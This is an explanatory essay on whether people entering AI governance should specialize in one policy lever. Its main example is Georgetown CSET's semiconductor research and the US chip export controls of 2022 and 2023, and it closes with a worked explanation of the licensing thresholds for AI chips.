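# Specializing in One AI Policy Lever: Chip Export Controls and the Case for Narrow Expertise

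## The advice to specialize and the case for staying general

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, rules and institutions that steer how companies and states build and use artificial intelligence. People who want to work in the field often hear that they should master one concrete policy tool instead of staying generalists. The usual example is the semiconductor research that Saif Khan and colleagues began in 2019 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and its link to the US chip export rules of 2022 and 2023. Other advisers recommend learning how government works, building a network and keeping options open, then specializing later.

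A policy lever is a specific legal or administrative tool that an identifiable body can use to change what companies or states do. For example, one government office has the power to refuse permission for a shipment of chips, which is a lever for pursuing the goal of keeping dangerous AI away from hostile armies. 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide that the career-advice nonprofit published in November 2025, distinguishes formal powers, which rest on legal authority, from informal ones such as coordination, research and argument. Most think tanks have only informal powers, so their specialists have to persuade the body that holds the lever they study.

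### How export controls work

Export controls are rules that require a government license before listed goods, software or technology go to certain countries, users or uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for items with both civilian and military uses. These include AI chips, the processors specialized for training and running AI models. According to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, 95 percent of products need no license, but exporters must find out for themselves whether theirs do. Those who need a license apply to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review the application. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the President. Agencies that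 disagree can take the dispute through several interagency bodies and ultimately to the President. BIS's license policy determines whether it weighs each application on its merits or starts from a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome with evidence. This policy can matter as much as the list of controlled items, because a chip that needs a license may sell in volume under case-by-case review but hardly at all under a presumption of denial.

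To change a rule, BIS drafts new text with technical help from other agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget asks six other departments to review it, but Congress does not vote on it. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts export controls from the ordinary procedure for federal rules, under which an agency usually has to publish a proposal and hear comments first, and requires only that the President notify one committee in each chamber in advance. BIS can therefore issue an interim final rule, which binds exporters before the comment period ends. It did so in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced chips in data centers abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS filed the text on November 16, the rule took effect on November 19, and comments run until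 January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, so an expert whose only contacts were at BIS would not have been talking to the people responsible for it.

### The advice to specialize

The advice took its present form in 2023, in guidance that people in AI safety and biosecurity wrote for newcomers. In the milder version, newcomers should first pick one relevant topic, try to become an expert on it, and write about it from the start. They should leave strategy research, meaning work on broad questions such as which goals AI governance should pursue, until they know enough detail to reason from. On this view, there were about two dozen topics that nobody had yet mastered as they apply to advanced AI, including the gaps in US export controls on China, the tracking of AI chips and the detection of data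 centers. A newcomer with no background could plausibly write something that advances knowledge of one of them within six months. The choice need not be permanent, since a person who studies one topic closely will branch out into related ones anyway.

The blunter version is to become an expert in something specific and boring, such as liability law, the big defense bills Congress passes every year, or the checks companies run on their customers to comply with export controls. Its example is a biosecurity specialist who got started by becoming very good at reading obscure government budgets. It comes with a warning about the "strategy spiral", in which someone spends many hours on strategy with little feedback from the world, little sense of what decision-makers would find useful, and no real method for making progress, so their thinking goes in circles.

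Both versions are practitioners' judgments and are not based on data about careers. The blunter one includes a caveat that its list of topics took about half an hour to compile and that some of them would turn out to be dead ends.

### The arguments and the replies

The strongest argument for specializing is that officials need specific suggestions to act on. A civil servant can't act on "improve disease monitoring", but can act on a request that a particular agency tell a particular sub-agency to raise a particular requirement. Similarly, a call to tighten chip controls leaves all the work to BIS, while a proposal that names the entry on the control list, the technical threshold and the license policy gives it much of what it needs to draft a rule.

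Critics answer that broad ideas have moved policy further than any such request, though more slowly. They point to *Silent Spring* and the environmental movement, Jane Jacobs and American city planning, and the European Union's carbon market, which came fairly directly out of abstract economics. These are good examples, but they are all successes, and nobody keeps a list of the abstract books that changed nothing. The carbon market also still needed people who could write its rules. The critics do show that broad ideas are a second kind of influence, which advice built around such requests doesn't cover.

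Some advocates of specializing go further and argue that broad analysis is worth little even when it succeeds. They reason that a very good model of a large question might raise someone's confidence in a claim from 25 to 75 percent, a factor of three, while one plan can be ten or a hundred times better than another. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because which plan is better often depends on the sort of claim the model is about.

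A separate argument for specializing is that when few people know a given detail, one more person who knows it is worth a lot. Miles Brundage (2024), who has worked at OpenAI, in universities and at the US Department of Energy, describes an AI policy job market with many junior researchers who need supervision and too few senior ones who can lead work on their own. He advises people to "have a niche" and to be the first or the best on some topic.

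The strongest objection to the scarcity argument is that a lawyer or a dedicated law student could settle many of the suggested questions in a week to six months. One suggestion was to study whether companies could patent a dangerous technology to stop others from using it. A critic rejected the idea in a few sentences, pointing out that a patent requires a full public description of the invention in return for at most 20 years of protection, so patenting the technology would reveal how it works. The objection is right about topics like this, which are really questions about existing law, but it is much weaker for topics that mix law with engineering and trade. A lawyer can work out what the export regulations allow BIS to do, but can't learn from them which performance threshold would catch the chips that matter for AI and spare the ones in games consoles, or who would make up the lost supply.

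Another argument for specializing is that it brings feedback. An engineer, an official or a trade statistic can show that a narrow proposal is wrong, and even a dead end teaches something if its author writes up why it failed. But an economist among the critics pointed out that research doesn't have to be narrow to get feedback. Economists who work on very broad questions get corrections from data, formal models and journal referees. One of them, Michael Webb, studied as a doctoral student whether new ideas are getting harder to find, and went on to senior work in the British government and at DeepMind. The critics have the stronger argument here. The warning against questions on which nobody can show the researcher to be wrong still holds, but someone who reads up on a boring topic alone at home can fall into the same trap. The blunter advisers partly concede this, since they discourage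 independent research and recommend a job in government or at a think tank with a reader in government who wants the analysis.

The last argument is that nobody can learn a field during a short policy window, the period when an issue has attention and a decision can be made. In two of 80,000 Hours' examples, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act a month and a half after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle* in 1906. When COVID-19 arrived, governments turned almost immediately to people who had spent years on biosecurity. Brundage makes the related point that papers can come too early, when they are too abstract to use, or too late, when they are specific but the decision has been made.

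Nobody knows which policy window will open, and someone who spends three years on a lever whose window never opens has prepared for an opportunity that doesn't come. Advocates of specializing reply that the first topic is provisional and that switching is easy, and Brundage likewise expects a niche to grow and change. That reply is less convincing in the case that matters most, when a window opens on another topic, because a specialist who switches only then is late. A generalist is late too, and has no specialty to switch from.

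### Career capital, and where the disagreement is only apparent

The main alternative to specializing early is to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help people get later jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital*, a chapter of its career guide, also counts character and savings. In the US policy guide, the organization puts career capital first among its five rules for choosing where to work and warns newcomers against focusing too narrowly on AI roles. An intern in Congress will not specialize in AI risk and will spend much of the day answering phones, but will gain contacts and a sense of how things get done, which may be worth more than an AI job that offers neither. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won’t matter*, from February 2026, advises readers, "Focus on career capital rather than specialisation."

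Yet the same article advises readers to build expertise before a policy window opens, and to consider whether they could be the person to consult when policy on a topic begins to move. This helps most in technical fields, where policy discussions often include few experts. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if people gain general experience first and specialize afterwards. The specialists of 2023 also want people to end up with both depth and breadth, but they recommend the opposite order, starting with one topic and moving outward to the broad questions.

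Much of the disagreement comes from having different jobs in mind. The milder advice to pick a topic was meant for people entering governance *research*, and its author referred readers interested in government jobs to general career guidance. *Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"* (Josephson, 2025) describes policy as a pipeline from ideas through advocacy to enforcement. Research needs deep subject knowledge, advocacy needs political skill, and implementation needs an understanding of bureaucratic process. 80,000 Hours makes similar distinctions between employers. Congressional staff have "mile-wide" portfolios and may find it hard to concentrate on what they care about, while federal agencies often reward technical expertise and think tanks can offer long research projects. Critics' objection that real influence requires a government post, and that such posts reward breadth, is therefore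 right about a Senate office but much less so about an agency that has to set a chip threshold.

Even governments that have long preferred generalists are reconsidering. Writing for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Grama and Thomas argue in *The end of the civil service generalist is welcome* that Whitehall's classic generalist was always a specialist in Parliament, ministers' needs and getting things through institutions. They want officials to keep that skill and add subject knowledge, which frequent moves between posts now prevent them from building. They also warn that too little movement narrows people and makes them worse at seeing how policies interact.

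Some of the disagreement is about the size of a specialty. TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?* (2025), which a communications intern wrote for a program that places technologists in Congress, urges engineers to find a niche early and promises that this "won't limit you". This advice is compatible with that of 80,000 Hours, because the niches are parts of fields such as cybersecurity or biotechnology, narrow enough to act on but broad enough to last. A person can specialize in one and still be flexible in every way that 80,000 Hours cares about. A single license requirement is a much smaller thing to stake a career on, and an intern's experience of entering the field is not evidence about whether to do so.

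### What remains in dispute

One disagreement that remains even when everyone is talking about the same job is over how research changes policy. A few critics hold that the best route is to work out what good outcomes and intermediate goals look like, then convince allies who already have influence. They think customer checks and patent law are too far from anything important to be the starting point. Specialists reply that officials can act on a large question only after someone has reduced it to a small one, and that few people are willing to do that work. The two sides disagree about where the bottleneck is, and the answer may change over time. One of the critics thought that detailed, ready-to-use proposals had become more valuable over the previous year because a policy window had opened, but that most of the big strategic questions still had only a single, very uncertain report behind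 them.

Advocates of specializing also think a wrong choice loses little, since it takes a few months and still produces a useful write-up. 80,000 Hours considers narrow goals risky because nobody can tell which institutions will matter in five years, and Brundage, though he talks about having a niche, calls planning for one dream job "impractical and unwise". These views differ mostly because they assume different commitments. A wrong choice wastes much less after six months on a topic than after a doctorate or years spent building a reputation tied to one party's favorite measure, and neither side recommends those larger commitments to most people.

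People who hire for AI governance roles at research groups and think tanks have said they want staff who can both judge whether a policy is good on balance and work out what a particular office would have to do to carry it out. They find few people who can do both. If they are right, whether someone starts as a generalist or a specialist matters less than whether they go on to learn the other skill.

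### Short timelines

Career advice also depends on how soon AI becomes very powerful. 80,000 Hours advises people who expect the key decisions within three to five years to focus on AI earlier, through a short master's degree rather than a doctorate, a fellowship that places people in government quickly, or a job with a member of Congress. This advice favors speed more than specialization. Congressional jobs are among the broadest available, and 80,000 Hours recommends them here because a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years.

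In the career guide's rough calculation, someone has five years in which their work can matter and spends the first on training that makes them 30 percent more productive in the other four. They do 5.2 years' worth of work (4 × 1.3), slightly more than the five they would have done without the training. In general, with a horizon of T years and a delay of d years, training is worthwhile only if it raises productivity by more than d/(T − d). A year of preparation has to add more than 25 percent when the horizon is five years, 50 percent when it is three, and 100 percent when it is two. Six months spent learning one policy lever has to add only a little over 20 percent on a three-year horizon. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for long preparation, whether general or narrow, but leave room for a specialty that can be learned quickly.

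The formula treats all years as equal, but policy windows make some years matter more than others. 80,000 Hours expects the most consequential moments to come when truly advanced systems are deployed or key treaties are signed, and advises people to be in the best possible position by then. In late 2025 it made an exception for people confident that human-level general AI was fairly likely by 2027 or sooner, because building career capital might not be worthwhile for them. At the end of 2026, that exception covers people who expect such AI within about a year. In the interview *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, the 80,000 Hours co-founder sets out scenarios ranging from such AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argues that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest. A new graduate has little influence to use now, and so loses less than a senior official by preparing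 for the later dates.

### When AI models supply the knowledge

A second recent question is what expertise is worth when an AI model can produce much of it on request. According to *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, 80,000 Hours told many people ten years ago to learn to code. That advice worked out well for years but is now doubtful, because the best models do short coding tasks better than most human experts. Knowing the text of a regulation seems vulnerable in the same way, since a model can draft an answer in minutes to a narrow question that would take a lawyer weeks.

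Opinions differ on whether AI favors generalists or specialists. *AI rewards generalists who can build new skills*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, encourages people to use AI to do tasks their teammates once did. It also predicts that demand for human skill will grow in many deep specialties, depending on how fast AI improves in each. Grama and Thomas think officials will need subject knowledge to "sense-check" what language models produce. That is a reason to keep some experts, though it weakens as the models make fewer mistakes.

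A stronger reason to specialize is that some of what a specialist knows isn't written down where a model could read it, such as how an office interprets its own rule, which department will object, and who is actually drafting the text. Some advocates of boring topics had already reached this view for other reasons, and concluded that the most powerful form of expertise more or less requires working in a government office for a time. Meanwhile, the written part is getting easier for everyone to learn, so people can pick up a first topic faster and lose less work if they abandon a bad one. This removes some of the risk that worried the generalists and some of the scarcity that the specialists were counting on.

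## CSET's chip research and the US export rules of 2022 and 2023

CSET began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Its director, Jason Matheny, had led IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, CSET planned to write briefings "tailored to policy communities" and to prepare its staff for key roles in policymaking. Because CSET planned from the start to send people into government, it is hard to separate the effect of its research from the effect of its staff taking government jobs.

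According to CSET's profile, Saif Khan came to CSET with two physics degrees, a law degree and a decade of experience as an intellectual property lawyer. That background suited chip controls, which are legal rules about engineering, but it makes Khan a poor example of the newcomer with no background who masters a topic in six months. Khan's first paper on chip controls came out in December 2019. CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020) explained what these processors are and why AI depends on them, and left it to other papers to identify the best targets for export controls. Khan's most detailed papers on chip controls followed in January and March 2021.

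### How the papers found chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that a few firms or countries control and others cannot soon replace. To find chokepoints, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides chip production into segments such as design, fabrication and fabrication tools. It estimates how much of a chip's value each segment adds and what share of each segment belongs to firms headquartered in each country. Multiplying these two figures for each segment and adding the results gives a country's share of the whole chain. By this measure the United States had 39 percent, its allies together 53 percent and China 6 percent.

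These totals are a poor guide to where a control would work. Chip design software added only 1.5 percent of the value, but US firms held 96 percent of that market, and nobody can design an advanced chip without it. Fabrication tools added 14.9 percent. US firms held 44 percent of that market, Japanese firms 29 percent, European firms 23 percent and Chinese firms 1 percent. Khan and colleagues therefore rated China's ability to make each individual machine and material. They called an item a chokepoint if China was weak at making it and only the United States and its allies could supply it. The ratings were their own judgments. They also warned that a firm's headquarters can be misleading, because many US firms have large operations in China.

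The most important chokepoint was photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, found that the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each. Only ASML and Nikon of Japan supplied the next best kind, argon fluoride immersion machines. Engineers name generations of chips in nanometers (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Khan estimated that without foreign lithography and other advanced tools, China's factories would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or smaller. Because the lithography suppliers were Dutch and Japanese, the United States could not cut off China's access alone.

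### What Khan recommended

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a policy brief (Khan, 2021), sets out the main recommendations in order. The first goal was to stop China from building more advanced chip factories by denying it equipment, certain materials and some software. If that failed or proved politically impossible, the fallback was to slow Chinese chip design. If China stayed dependent on imported chips, the United States and its allies could control who in China received them and for what uses.

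Much of the equipment was already on the US control list, but licensing officers reviewed applications case by case and usually approved them. Khan therefore asked for a presumption of denial when the buyer was a Chinese chip factory, and compared four cutoffs. A 45 nm cutoff would leave China with chips 25 times as costly to use as the best available, but would put $9.6 billion a year of equipment sales at risk. A 16 nm cutoff would leave it with chips five times as costly and put only $1.1 billion at risk. Advocates of specializing have this kind of detail in mind when they say officials need proposals they can act on.

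The brief was much more permissive on chips themselves. Khan wanted to deny them to the Chinese state, supercomputing centers, human-rights violators and firms that work with the military, "with exports broadly permitted for peaceful, commercial uses". Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on US and allied chips, while the Chinese state subsidized its own industry by about $15 billion a year. Broad chip controls could therefore severely and permanently harm the US industry. For AI chips, Khan proposed that sellers report who was buying what, with narrow controls to follow if buyers used the chips for military purposes or developed AI unsafely.

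### What the rules restricted

BIS announced the first rule on October 7, 2022. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the rule's four parts, which cover AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment. The rule also relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology, so a factory in Taiwan could no longer make a high-end AI chip for a Chinese designer, even if no part of the chip passed through the United States.

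CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022) records how the head of BIS explained the rule three weeks later at another Washington think tank. Estevez added a further restriction, on US persons who help Chinese factories make the most advanced chips. Set beside Khan's proposals, the rule looks like this:

| Subject | Khan's proposals, 2019 to 2021 | October 2022 rule |
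|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Presumption of denial for Chinese factories, above all for lithography | Presumption of denial for Chinese factories, covering tools that only US firms made |
| Cutoff for logic chips | 28 or 16 nm more sustainable than 45 nm | 16 nm |
| Allied firms' factories in China | Exempt under conditions | Case-by-case review |
| Components of equipment | Control them | License requirement |
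| Repairs and know-how | Control technical data | License requirement for US persons |
| Design software | Withhold from Chinese factories, and from chip designers only as a backup | No factory anywhere may make high-end AI chips for Chinese designers |
| Materials | Control photomasks and photoresists | Not among the four parts in CSIS's account |
| AI chips | Deny to military and state users, allow commercial sales | Presumption of denial for every buyer in China |
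| Allies | Act together or not at all | United States acted first |

The export rules on equipment closely match CSET's proposals, even in details that an official would not have reached by accident, such as the separate treatment of allied firms' factories. The proposal on components came partly from the March 2021 report on chipmaking equipment, in which CSET researchers recommended controls on the light sources, laser amplifiers and optics used in lithography machines.

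On chips, the rule did nearly the opposite of what Khan had proposed. It covered only powerful chips designed to work together in data centers, so most chip sales to China could continue, and it put much less revenue at risk than a ban on all advanced chips would have. But it made no exception for peaceful commercial buyers of the chips it covered. According to CSIS, even a US company running a data center in China could no longer buy these chips.

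Khan's brief and the 2022 rule differed in strategy as well as scope. In *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Sheehan (2022) describes a long debate in Washington over whether to damage China's capabilities now or preserve American leverage for later. Selling China good chips preserved that leverage by keeping Chinese designers and factories dependent on foreign partners. On chips, Khan's brief favored preserving leverage, while the 2022 rule prioritized damaging capabilities.

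Officials had a practical reason to abandon end-use limits. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, but shell companies kept buying them, and one of the centers used the banned chips to build new world-leading machines. CSIS concludes that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military from commercial buyers.

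The October 2023 update moved further from Khan's published position. It covered a much larger set of chips and equipment (Allen, 2025). It restricted the chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market after the first rule, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had publicly criticized (Fortune, 2023). It also applied to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China.

### The evidence that CSET influenced the rules

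Similarities between CSET's proposals and the rules suggest that CSET had influence but prove little by themselves, because other people were making the same proposals. In 2021, NSCAI recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopt a presumption of denial for equipment capable of making chips at 16 nm and below (van Gerven, *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*). That recommendation is closer to the final equipment rule than Khan's list of four possible cutoffs. But Matheny served on the commission while running CSET, so the commission can't count as an independent source.

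Even a shared phrase may not show that CSET's research influenced the rules. Khan wrote in 2021 that the United States could win over the Dutch and Japanese by putting "skin in the game", meaning that it should restrict its own firms too. Estevez used the same words in October 2022 to explain why the United States had acted first. But in CNAS's transcript, he says the allies kept asking for this. An official could have got the idea from Khan's brief, the negotiations or both.

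Testimony is weaker evidence of CSET's influence on the rules. Khan testified on strategic competition with China before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee while at CSET, so senators wanted to hear about the subject. But Congress does not vote on BIS rules, and an invitation to testify is little evidence of what the rules' drafters read.

The movement of staff is much stronger evidence. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration from CSET by 2021. Chris McGuire, who had led research at NSCAI, joined too. They were working at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office before Biden signed off on the controls, which he had done by early 2022, well before the October rule.

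Khan, Buchanan and McGuire also held government jobs relevant to export controls. Khan became a director for technology and national security at the NSC, according to ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory where Khan also held a post. Khan later advised the Commerce Secretary, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*, and so worked on export controls at both the White House and the department responsible for them. Buchanan held the same NSC title before becoming the White House special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). The Council on Foreign Relations profile *Chris McGuire* credits McGuire with crafting and carrying out the administration's semiconductor export controls while at the NSC.

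Officials' accounts mostly support this picture. The Wire China reports that the group had instructions to begin work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition, and that AI chips were an extension of that plan. The CSET papers also put equipment first. The article describes Khan as having helped design the controls, and quotes Gregory Allen of CSIS calling CSET and NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on the question. However, many of the interviewees were anonymous, and former officials may be inclined to describe their own side's work as carefully planned.

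The instruction to work on equipment controls may well have come before Khan's two most detailed reports, which appeared in January 2021, the month the transition ended. The 2019 paper, unpublished drafts or conversations could still have influenced it. The evidence suggests that CSET contributed more through the people it supplied, who already understood the industry and the regulations, than through its reports.

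### Rival explanations

Many of the ideas were government policy before CSET wrote about them. According to Sheehan, US officials persuaded the Dutch in 2018 not to license ASML's most advanced machines for sale to Chinese factories, a year before Khan's first paper identified lithography as the main chokepoint. The Trump administration put the Chinese telecommunications firm Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, extended the foreign direct product rule to it in 2020, and then blacklisted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC. Khan's 2021 brief cites the Huawei rule as proof that the method worked, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had complied.

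Pottinger (2026), who was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told Congress that Trump began the controls and Biden "expanded" them. Pottinger has an interest in the credit, but McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, gave The Wire China a similar account. He said that the analysts had recognized the chokepoint and that Trump's team had shown the government had the tools to use it. Some staff also worked under both presidents. Just Security's *Thomas Krueger* describes an NSC director who coordinated export control policy from 2020 to 2022.

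These earlier steps explain only part of the 2022 rule. They targeted named companies or single machines, while the new rule covered all of China and also restricted components and the work of US persons. CSET's work helps explain the controls on components, but not the country-wide chip ban, which went against Khan's published advice.

The ban owes more to decisions by senior officials. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan backed the plan, and said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. In a 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra rejected the idea of keeping China "addicted" to US technology, because in sector after sector China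 had bought foreign products only until it could make its own. His argument counts against the leverage strategy in Khan's brief, though he made it three years after the rule.

Tarun Chhabra's role in government only partly competes with CSET's research as an explanation for the rules. *Tarun Chhabra*, a profile by the Washington research institute ICAS, shows that he was a senior fellow at CSET before joining the Biden administration. CSET may have sharpened his views on chips, but he had already gained government experience at the Pentagon and on Obama's NSC.

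The timing also depended on Nvidia, which was about to begin full production of its H100 chip. Officials wanted to act before Chinese firms could buy it. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China held large military exercises around the island. One former official said these created an "enabling environment" for the controls. By then the plan was well advanced and the president had already made his decision, so the crisis sped up the controls but did not prompt them. This supports the argument that preparation has to come before a policy window opens.

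### What one success can show

CSET's chip work became a well-known example because it preceded a major rule, so it is weak evidence of how often specializing succeeds. If an institute works on 20 topics, each with an independent 5 percent chance of leading to a major rule, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The institute will probably have a success to point to, even though each specialist had only a 5 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but CSET did have many projects, and nobody has published a count of the researchers there or elsewhere who mastered a policy lever that officials never used.

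CSET was also unusually well funded and well connected. Two further grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought Open Philanthropy's support for CSET to about $102 million. Few specialists have an employer with that much money, a director with Matheny's standing in the intelligence community, and colleagues about to take senior White House jobs. Someone with Khan's knowledge but none of these advantages might have written the same papers and had far less effect.

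Influence also doesn't guarantee the result a funder or researcher wanted. In 2019 Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which it thought could worsen the risks from AI. Former CSET staff later helped design controls that Sullivan defended in 2022 as a way of keeping the largest possible lead. Khan changed position as well, and in 2025 told The Wire China that unlimited sales of even a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip would amount to canceling the policy. Khan's knowledge of the industry and the law remained useful after the government had set aside the recommendation on chips. This supports learning a policy lever thoroughly more than it supports committing to one proposal about it.

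The case shows that a specialist can learn a supply chain and its legal rules in detail, join the government before a decision, and help write the policy. But Khan did not do this alone. The colleague whom former officials name as a key architect was closer to a generalist, a former Pentagon speechwriter who knew how to get four departments to agree. The chip rules needed both kinds of skill, so they are poor evidence that either one is enough.

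## How to choose a lever, learn it and get proposals used

Saif Khan came to chip controls with degrees in physics and law and ten years of legal practice. Most people choosing a policy lever start with much less, but they can find out fairly quickly whether one is worth learning. They need to check which risk it affects, who has the legal power to use it, how many people already understand it, when the next decision on it is due, and whether they could get a job working on it.

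### Choosing a lever

A lever should connect to a serious risk through steps that a person can write down. For chip controls, the steps are that advanced AI models need thousands of specialized chips, few companies can make these chips, and a government that can block their sale can therefore limit who builds such models. 80,000 Hours' *AI hardware*, a career review, adds that chips are physical and countable, which makes them a promising target for rules. It also warns that restricting them could raise tensions between countries or concentrate power, so the list of steps should include the ways the lever could do harm.

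The next step is to identify the body that can act and the law that allows it to. If an agency already has the power, a proposal needs officials to agree. Otherwise it needs new legislation first, which can take years and requires different skills.

Scarcity of experts is harder to judge. The same review estimated that in mid-2023 about 10 to 20 full-time researchers were working on the governance of computing power with a focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Another 3 to 12 were forecasting AI progress from trends in hardware. The reviewer got these figures by asking around, and they are more than three years old. They also leave out the trade lawyers and chip engineers who know much of the same material. A newcomer may learn more by asking several people in the field one detailed question. Another expert would probably help if they all recommend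 the same overworked person, but may not if none of them can see why the question matters.

Some decisions come with a date, such as a comment deadline or the annual defense bill. Recurring decisions are safer to prepare for than one-time decisions, because someone who misses one round can be ready for the next. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reported that the government expected to revise the chip rules every year.

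Job eligibility is worth checking early, because study won't change it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, some US government posts require citizenship, and some also require a security clearance, which is slow and hard to get. Many jobs outside government require neither.

At the end of 2026, five levers compare roughly as follows. The entries on experts are judgments, not counts.

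| Lever | Link to a serious risk | Who has the power | Existing experts | Next decision | Access to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limit who can train and run advanced AI | BIS | Few in AI governance, more in industry and trade law | Comments on remote access close January 19, 2027 | US citizens for many government posts |
| Model evaluations and standards | Can reveal dangerous abilities before release | NIST, the US standards agency, writes standards but is not a regulator | Few who can both run tests and write rules | No single date | Auditors and companies, as well as government |
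| Security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Keeps thieves and hostile states from copying a model | Mostly the AI companies themselves | Many security engineers, few in policy | Depends on companies or new laws | Clearance for intelligence work |
| Liability and insurance | Makes companies pay for harm they cause | Courts, legislatures and insurers | Many lawyers, few who know AI well | Whenever a case or bill arrives | A law license to practice, rarely a clearance |
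| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Sets safety duties for the most capable models | European Commission, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | Few with technical training | Possible at any time | Mostly EU citizens at the Commission |

Chip controls and the EU AI Act have the strongest legal power, because government bodies can act on them without new legislation. The choice between the two often depends on citizenship. Evaluations and the security of model weights suit engineers, who may achieve more inside an AI company than in government, since the companies still make most of the decisions. Lawyers can easily move into liability work, but compensation does little about a harm too large for any company to pay for.

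Chip controls also have unusual political support. 80,000 Hours reports that in January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud. That vote alone did not make the bill law, but with so much agreement, one more person who favors strict controls adds little. People who can tell whether a rule will do what it is meant to do are scarce.

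### Learning a lever: the chip threshold

Mastering a lever means knowing what the legal text covers, how the technology works, how companies will respond, and who decides. The threshold that determines which AI chips need a license is a good example because anyone can check it with public documents and a calculator.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 rule, defines the restricted chips in an entry numbered 3A090. A chip needed a license for China only if it reached two limits at once:

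- **Computing:** its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, came to 4,800 or more.
- **Communication:** it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

Communication matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and these must constantly share their results.

Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length corrects for this. The data sheet for the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, gives 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed by its bit length gives 4,992 (312 × 16 = 624 × 8), slightly above the limit. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit for link speed, so the chip needed a license.

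Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800. Lenovo's product guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the same 312 trillion operations per second but a link speed of 400 GB/s. The A800 still scored 4,992 on computing, but its link speed was below the communication limit, so it needed no license under this entry. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes an Nvidia spokesperson saying that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. That mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s.

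In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the communication limit. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a license for any data-center chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more, including the A800. BIS now called the score "total processing performance" and defined it more carefully.

If the rule limited only computing power, customers could buy more chips that were each smaller. BIS therefore added performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The A100 measures 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 / 826, or 6.04. BIS set the threshold at 5.92, which *All In*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out is just below the A100's density. Data-center chips at or above that threshold needed a license if they scored at least 1,600. If Nvidia had split the A100 into three equal chips, each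 would have scored 1,664 at the same density, and the rule would still have applied. If it had split the A100 into four, each would have scored 1,248, too low for the rule to apply.

A second tier covered data-center chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Companies could sell these to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days.

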